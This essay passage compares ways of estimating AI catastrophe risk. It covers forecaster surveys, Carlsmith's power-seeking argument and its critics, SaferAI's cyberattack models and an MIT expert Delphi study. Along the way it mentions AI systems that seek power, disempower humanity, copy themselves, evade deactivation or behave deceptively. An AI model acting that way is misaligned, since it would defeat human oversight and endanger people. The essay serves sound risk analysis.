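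By this measure, even each person's own best question had little value. The median was 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. Several questions that are popular in public debate had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth averages 4% or more and whether the government makes companies test AI systems before release.

The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

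The best question for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
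|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Averaging their odds gives a 22% chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the study's logarithmic scale, the question removes about 5% of their disagreement. Both reductions depend on using the averaged probability. By Yael's own odds, her estimate will stay the same on average. The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than she does.

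Short-term expectations therefore explain little of the gap, at least when each question is considered separately. The organisers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises happening together, which could matter much more. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%.

### Asking experts for better questions

A weak set of questions could also produce this result. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way of finding strong questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, then named events, typically by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change it substantially. Their answers formed a conditional tree, a diagram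 in which each event leads to a revised probability of the next event and of extinction. A writing team turned the events into 75 questions.

Eight superforecasters, all veterans of the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each question. The best questions went into a longer survey, which allowed around 20 minutes per question. Eleven concerned experts also answered part of it. For the superforecasters, the new questions with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The method works, but the website questions were a low baseline. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, travel, housing or jobs. It averaged only 3.6% of the maximum informativeness, and one respondent accounted for most of that.

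The experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.6% of the maximum. The most informative question, at nearly 15%, was whether the world would still lack a highly capable and demonstrably aligned AI system in 2070. If the experts are right about what would change their minds, most of that evidence will arrive decades from now.

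McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to imagine combinations of four warning signs: the lockout from money and votes, cheap extinction-level germs, an AI system shut down for seeking power, and AI accidents that kill more than a million people and draw a weak response. If all four came true, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise from 0.94% to roughly 10%. The experts' average was already 17% without assuming any of them.

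Only one of the 75 questions has a 2026 deadline, and none has an earlier one. Its answer is yes if at least two of three things have happened: AI alone has written three review articles in reasonably prominent journals, AI alone has written three apps in commercial use, and more than 70% of leading mechanical engineers say they could not do their current research without AI. To settle it, someone has to decide what "alone" means and perhaps survey engineers. Most of the 2030 questions can be answered yes at any time, but can't be answered no until the deadline.

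The question on deception has an especially low bar. It resolves "yes" if a top AI company publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively, and a laboratory test result might be enough. The experts gave this a 66% chance and the superforecasters 32%. A "yes" would roughly triple the superforecasters' estimated probability of extinction, to somewhat under 1%, and leave the experts' almost unchanged, so it would narrow the gap between the groups very little, whatever kind of deception was reported.

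People may also misjudge what would change their minds. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration spent ten minutes considering a scenario in which AI kills people in two incidents, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After they spent an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than their initial estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

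### When, and how bad

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers, at a participant's suggestion, asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the world's population falling by more than half, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which a bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
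|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40% because the median forecaster differs from period to period.) A question that ends in 2100 covers nine-tenths of the risk the concerned group expects but only a fifth of the risk the sceptics expect. Moving the deadline to 2200 would cut the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' from almost five to about two.

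Some of the disagreement is therefore about when and not whether, but how much depends on how the gap between the groups is measured. Widening the definition while keeping the 2100 deadline shrinks the ratio between their estimates from about 170 to less than five, and extending the deadline then brings it down to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 points to 27, and only the longer horizon reduces it, to 10. Ratios are more useful for a government that cares about the difference between a negligible risk and a serious one, and by that measure the groups differ mainly over how bad things will get this century.

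The two groups also worry about different outcomes, even when their totals are similar. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance of a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%. The disagreement goes beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. The groups' median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 were still 32% and 1%. Some of their agreement over a thousand years may be shared ignorance, since people who have no idea what the year 2800 will be like may well settle on a middling number.

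Both groups thought powerful AI was likely but disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, as with self-driving cars, and slow progress in robotics. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

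The other large disagreement was about the goals AI systems will have. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and remove whatever could stop it, including people. Sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely, and pointed out that violence and deception have serious drawbacks. Together, these differences in long-term expectations account for more of the gap than anything else the organisers measured.

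### Where the burden of proof lies

Rosenberg and colleagues saw a more general disagreement behind many of these differences. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics believed that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group thought human survival was the outcome that needed explaining, because the arrival of a cleverer species has often been fatal for less clever ones.

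One concerned participant called the two groups' styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". In default-success reasoning, a sceptic lists what must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four steps and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. In default-failure reasoning, a concerned forecaster lists what must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three conditions and each has a 90% chance of being met, the risk is 27%. The probabilities for each step and condition are invented and look moderate, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' medians.

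This explanation is plausible but the least tested of the four. The organisers inferred it from what participants wrote and did not measure how much of the gap it explains. The best numerical support is that each group's most informative question was about people who reason as that group does. Participants probably meant that they trusted such people to change their minds only for good reasons, not that they would follow the crowd. They did not extend that trust to the other side.

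### One side wrong, too little evidence, or different meanings

Differences in definition can't explain the main result, because everyone in the project estimated the same carefully defined event. They explain more of the public disagreement. For example, one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project agrees with the concerned group on most points but thinks extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Either figure could be called that person's P(doom). The label "sceptics" is also misleading, because some people in that group considered themselves worried, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

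A lack of evidence is an explanation that fits the results better. When people have little evidence, they rely on their starting assumptions, and eight weeks of discussion produced arguments but few new facts. The passage of time may change estimates more than debate does. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who answered McCaslin and colleagues' last survey raised their estimates about fourfold, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. But the lack of evidence also counts against the most confident people in both groups. It can't justify the estimate of one in a billion that one sceptic gave at the start, or the 65% at the other extreme.

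One side may still be wrong. On the same evidence, 20% and 0.12% can't both be reasonable estimates of the same event, unless almost any starting assumption is reasonable. The pace of AI progress has so far slightly favoured the worriers, as the tournament's forecasts about the mathematical olympiad showed. But the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so faster progress undermines their timing more than their belief that people will survive it.

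Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence about which group was right. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%, so it would raise the odds in the sceptics' favour by a factor of only 1.25.

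## Splitting the estimate into steps and multiplying

The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration both expected powerful AI this century, but disagreed about what would follow. Readers can't see this kind of disagreement from a single probability of extinction. If people instead give a probability for each step towards catastrophe, readers can see where they differ and multiply the probabilities to get the overall estimate.

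Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and Carlsmith assigns each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

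1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
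5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Stopping the multiplication early gives the probability of milder outcomes. Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four premises multiply to a 13.5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is more than twice the probability he gave to an existential catastrophe.

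In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the total had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the first five premises by 6 to 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the product to 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

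Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, most using the same six premises. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the premises' probabilities, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with the superforecasters' medians and the estimates of two reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

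| Premise | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 75% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity disempowered | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
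| Product of the six | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% |
| Overall answer | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about when APS systems will be feasible, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million. Nearly all of that difference comes from the third premise, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and the fifth, where they differ by a factor of 190.

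The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose product was 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith. But they thought the last three together were about fifty times less likely than Carlsmith did. The adversarial collaboration found a similar pattern. Part of the gap comes from the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave this only a 40% chance, and Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. Without that premise, the products are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

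Carlsmith lowered the estimate only a little in response, because he found the superforecasters' written arguments mostly unpersuasive and because their record on such distant questions is unproven.

### Why more steps give a lower answer

Nate Soares, whose own estimate was above 77%, calls 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares and others suspect that splitting an estimate into steps and multiplying pushes the result down. Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, named this problem the "multiple stage fallacy".

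Part of the problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. The table shows the product when someone gives every step the same probability.

| Number of steps | 80% each | 90% each | 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 94% |
| 12 | 7% | 28% | 89% |

A forecaster who should assign 99% to each of six steps but never goes above 90% will get 53% instead of 94% after multiplying. If each step is split in two and the forecaster still assigns 90% to each, the estimate falls to 28%, even though the risk is the same.

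The same habit can also exaggerate a risk. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. The risk in each year is only 1%, but together the estimates imply a 63% chance that the AI kills everyone within the century. The bias lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the forecaster splits into steps. Carlsmith split catastrophe into steps, so in his case the bias lowers the estimated risk.

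Carlsmith checked for this by shortening the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith was already used to the longer version and tried to keep the figures consistent. The superforecasters' answers are stronger evidence, because their medians multiply to 0.2% but their direct answer for all six premises was 1%. Some of that difference may arise because the medians for different premises can come from different people. A fivefold error would still matter to anyone relying on the total, though it is far smaller than the differences between reviewers.

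### Steps that rise and fall together

Another criticism, that multiplying treats the steps as independent, does not apply to Carlsmith's formula, because each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. These conditional probabilities are psychologically hard to estimate. By the fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which companies have deployed dangerous systems, warnings have failed and the damage has passed a trillion dollars, and then judge that world instead of today's.

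Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.295, or 30%.

The forecaster is wrong to leave the second step at 50%. If the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%.

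The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends a newer estimate against this objection. It has five stages at which humanity might escape, and the chances of failing to escape multiply to

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog says that each figure already assumes failure at the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply when a story needs many things to be true. Harms replies that people can tell themselves to assume the earlier failures without actually doing so. The second and third stages are the most likely to be correlated. The second is a 70% chance that ordinary training makes AI safe, and the third is a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training fails. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is harder than people hoped, so better methods are more likely to fail too. If their chance of success were only 40%, the total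 would double to 5.2%.

### Disasters outside the chain

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity even if nobody has a strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That still excludes deliberate misuse of AI, which can add more risk than the chain covers. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse an 8% chance of causing disaster, compared with 2.6% for misalignment. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% was also well above the 44% implied by the six figures.

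Soares would instead list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith did restate his premises in positive terms, but only by subtracting each probability from 100%, so the result was bound to agree with his original estimate. A real test would need a separate list of conditions for survival, written by someone who hadn't seen the first list. If the probabilities of catastrophe and survival then added up to far from 100%, at least one of them would be wrong.

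In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith makes the general reply that a forecaster who doesn't split a claim into steps can overlook how many things it requires. Someone who says "10%" outright may not have considered whether companies would want to deploy such systems or whether anyone would respond to a trillion dollars of damage. The objections to multiplying show that the product may be wrong, but not that a direct guess would be better.

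### Treating each step as a range

Carlsmith multiplied a single figure for each step, although these figures were very uncertain. Alex Bates, a health economist, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that this uncertainty changes the answer. Bates entered the paper in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund had put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI.

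Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents assumed that AGI would be invented and answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, with no deadline. The average answers multiplied to 18.7%. The same people gave 23.2% when asked directly for the total, so splitting the question lowered the group's estimate only slightly.

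Bates then used a method that three researchers had devised to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. More than half of the combinations gave a risk below 3%, and Bates reported a best estimate of 1.6%.

A smaller example shows how the average differs from the typical combination. Suppose there are three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, which gives eight equally likely combinations.

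| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, but seven of the eight combinations are below that, and the one dangerous combination accounts for almost three-quarters of the mean. A high value at one step can't make up for a low value at another, because multiplying by 90% or even 100% never raises the product.

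Bates got 1.6% by converting each combination's risk to odds and taking the geometric mean (multiplying *n* numbers together and taking the *n*th root) instead of the ordinary mean. In the example above, this gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%. Forecasters often use this rule to combine different people's opinions, but critics pointed out that it is wrong for combining possible states of the world. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the disaster happens 12.5% of the time, and a gambler who bet against it at odds based on 3.2% would lose money on average. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the combinations carried a risk above 35%. Those alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean was about 9.7%.

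Even that figure is probably too low to summarize what respondents believed, because the computer mixed different people's answers as if they were unrelated. If one person gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the 10% answers. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric figure to 2.3%. In another check, removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric figure to about 7%. Bates thought the central point still held, since low-risk combinations still outnumbered high-risk ones.

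Bates is right that an average can hide two situations that call for different responses, even though the 1.6% figure shouldn't be used as the probability of catastrophe. Bates gave the example of someone buying a house with a 10% annual risk of an electrical fire, who then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired it and 1% if someone else did. The buyer should find out who did the wiring. For AI, Bates concluded that it would be most useful to find out whether people could stop a system that was trying to take over. This is one of the two steps on which Thorstad and Kokotajlo disagreed most.

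### Asking about attacks instead of catastrophes

Newer risk models split the question into parts that experts may know something about. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, led by the research organisation SaferAI. Each model calculates

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

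In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each attack twenty times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would be about five times as high, at $101 million. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network, obtaining administrator rights and spreading to other machines.

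The team first estimated each factor without AI, using intelligence on real attacks and past cases. To estimate how AI would change these factors, it asked nine cybersecurity experts questions such as how likely a given kind of attacker is to complete one step against a given target with help from an AI model that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The experts answered, discussed their differences and answered again. They gave each quantity as a best guess with a range, according to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A computer then drew values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of annual damage.

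In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios. Defenders could also use the models to decide where to focus. In attacks on small companies, obtaining administrator rights was harder than spreading through the network for attackers without AI, but late-2025 AI reversed that order.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Only one of the nine scenarios used human experts' estimates of AI's effect, because getting them for a single scenario takes eight weeks and costs $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Language models simulated the experts for the other eight. On the scenario that both groups answered, the language models gave similar probabilities but often much lower figures for the number of attackers or the size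 of the damage, and they were more confident. The risk models also assume that the factors are independent and that defences stay the same as AI improves.

SaferAI points to nuclear power as a precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic calculation of reactor risk, and in 1979 it partly rejected the findings. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with faults of this kind. The precedent is a better reason to use such models to find weak points than to trust their totals. Nuclear engineers could test valves and pumps, whereas much of SaferAI's model rests on judgement.

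### Whether the parts beat a direct answer

A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to the experts and ask them for the annual damage. Multiplying fixed factors leaves out how people react. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. An expert asked for the total can account for both. The commenter would still ask experts to explain their answers, perhaps with their own calculations, but wouldn't let one fixed formula determine the result.

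SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily, and that people asked for a total may be imagining quite different attacks. A model with separate parts also shows where the risk comes from. The commenter was unimpressed by the agreement, arguing that if experts agree about every part but not about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that the organisers' formula hides this disagreement.

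The commenter is right that agreement is no evidence of accuracy if the formula leaves out something important. But SaferAI's strongest argument doesn't depend on agreement. A company deciding which defence to buy needs to know which step of an attack AI makes easier, and a direct estimate of the total can't show that.

It is still unclear whether splitting an estimate into steps makes it more accurate. SaferAI cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved people's estimates, but accepts that these findings may not apply to its risk models and that errors in combining the parts could cancel the benefit. It had not yet compared the models with real incidents. The comparison between human experts and language models tested only whether they agreed, so it doesn't show whether either was right. A fair test would be to have some experts estimate next year's ransomware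 losses directly and others estimate the separate factors, then check both results against the recorded losses.

Success in that test would provide little evidence about the accuracy of Carlsmith's 5%, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a starting point. SaferAI's researchers say they are taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

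## Rating separate risks instead of one total

Carlsmith and SaferAI each broke one kind of danger into steps. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with the University of Queensland on a Delphi study that instead listed many dangers and asked specialists how bad each was likely to get. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries.

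The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The list condenses 1,725 risks that an earlier project had collected from 74 published frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They first answered in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the group's ratings and one another's anonymous comments, and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

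For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause between 2025 and 2030.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
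| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has put online, covers ten kinds of harm. Besides injury and financial loss, these include harm to privacy, democracy, civil rights and the environment. The catastrophic level includes "authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state". Experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so an outcome could count as catastrophic in this study without killing anyone.

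Everyone answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### What the experts found most severe

With business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks that Saeri and colleagues rank as most severe. For false information, the figure with mitigations comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

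| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 7% |

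"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or AI systems with the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

The ranking uses mean severity, not the chance of catastrophe. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, negligible harm counts as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5, and the mean weights each level by its probability. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, while a second is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the expected financial loss is at most $100 million for the first and at least $50 billion for the second, because each level is about a hundred times as costly as the one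 below.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mistakenly presented the five most severe risks as the five most probable catastrophes. PPC Land reported a 17% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, and misalignment also had about a 17% chance, so both were more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information. Axios also described a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, although a $100 billion loss with no deaths would have counted as a catastrophe.

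With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. All 24 risks remained at 5% or more. The experts thought mitigations would cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the risk from environmental harm by less than a third. But they had only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

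### What the ratings imply about the total

Nobody asked the experts how likely it was that at least one of the 24 risks would turn catastrophic. The answer depends on how the risks are related. If they were independent, with 18 of them at 10% and the other six at 5%, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

At the other extreme, every catastrophe might count under the most probable risk, dangerous capabilities, even if it also counts under others. The total probability would then be 21.5%, the same as for that risk alone. It can't be lower, because a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is also a catastrophe from AI.

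If the risks had a common cause, the total would fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 25% chance that advanced AI proves very hard to manage, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of turning catastrophic, and otherwise none of them can. The correct rating for each risk is then 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 25%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high total risk from their results, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they add that the categories overlap and that nobody should combine the figures. They are right to reject the 89% total. But the ratings still have implications for the total, one of which holds however the risks are related.

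Adding up the 24 probabilities gives the average number of risks that the experts expect to turn catastrophic by 2030. This holds for independent and overlapping risks alike. With the published figures for the top five, 10% for 13 others and 5% for the remaining six, the sum is 2.5. The total probability must therefore satisfy

P(at least one) = 2.5 / (average number of catastrophic risks if there is at least one).

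The total could be as low as 21.5% only if futures with any catastrophe had catastrophes under almost 12 of the 24 headings on average. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic, an expert could reasonably count it under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. It is harder to see why the same future would usually also include catastrophes from toxic content, loss of privacy and unequal performance across groups. If the average were four headings, the total would be about 62%.

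The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave much lower figures. Its experts' medians imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts had the same threshold for damage, but their threshold for deaths was a million. The panel's event should therefore be far more likely, unless most of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind were intangible or too gradual to count as an event. Yet 16% is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

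### Why the ratings are higher than the panel's

Part of the difference arises because the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians and Saeri and colleagues report means, which can be far apart. If all 84 specialists in weapons and cyberattacks answered, the interval for that area, 15.1–27.5%, implies a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of about 29 percentage points. Answers spread symmetrically around a mean of 21% could range only from 0% to 42%, so their standard deviation could not exceed 21 points. Many answers must therefore lie well below the mean and a few far above it.

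If the median for dangerous capabilities were just a quarter below the mean, it would match the panel's 16%. The gap was larger in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median was less than a third of the mean. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

Intangible harms explain more of the gap for some risks than for others. An expert who thinks AI could end democracy in much of the world should rate power centralization highly, even if it causes few deaths and no measurable loss. The panel's question excludes that outcome. But cyberattacks and weapons mostly destroy property and kill people, so intangible harms probably explain little of their 21%.

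The experts' written comments show another difference. The panel forecast an event, whereas the Delphi experts estimated all the harm from a risk over five years. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one commenter thought that scams using AI already cost more than that. Anyone who reads the scale this way should consider a catastrophe almost certain. Another commenter pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would lose $100 billion in a year out of work, and called this "entirely possible in benign or flourishing paths for the future". Most experts can't have counted ordinary losses like this, or the averages would have been much higher than 21%, but a small group who did could have raised the averages considerably.

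It was also unclear how much harm to attribute to AI. One expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so some of them die waiting for a transplant. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, they might have fared no better without the formula. The expert asked whether to count all the deaths or only the difference from a world without AI. For cybercrime, where criminals were stealing billions before they had AI, the losses could reach the catastrophic level under one count but not the other.

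The choice of experts may have contributed too. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and some volunteered through a public form. They also rated the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones they worry about most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters. But a lack of proven forecasting skill alone doesn't explain the gap well, because the superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the panel's AI experts did.

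The format of the question could have raised the lowest ratings. People who have to divide points among several options tend to give something to each, and an expert with no opinion might give each of the five levels 20 points. If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest gave catastrophe no chance, the average would be 5%, roughly the lowest figure for any of the 24 risks with mitigations. Not all the experts spread their points this way, since one gave negligible harm 0% and another put everything on substantial and severe harm. Asking a random half of the experts directly about catastrophe would be a good test. This might not lower the figures, though, since the direct question produced the higher average in the AI Impacts survey.

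The scale also had a gap between severe losses, which ended at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which began at $100 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct answer, so some may have rounded up to catastrophic and others down to severe. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it when experts who tested the questionnaire found it too low.

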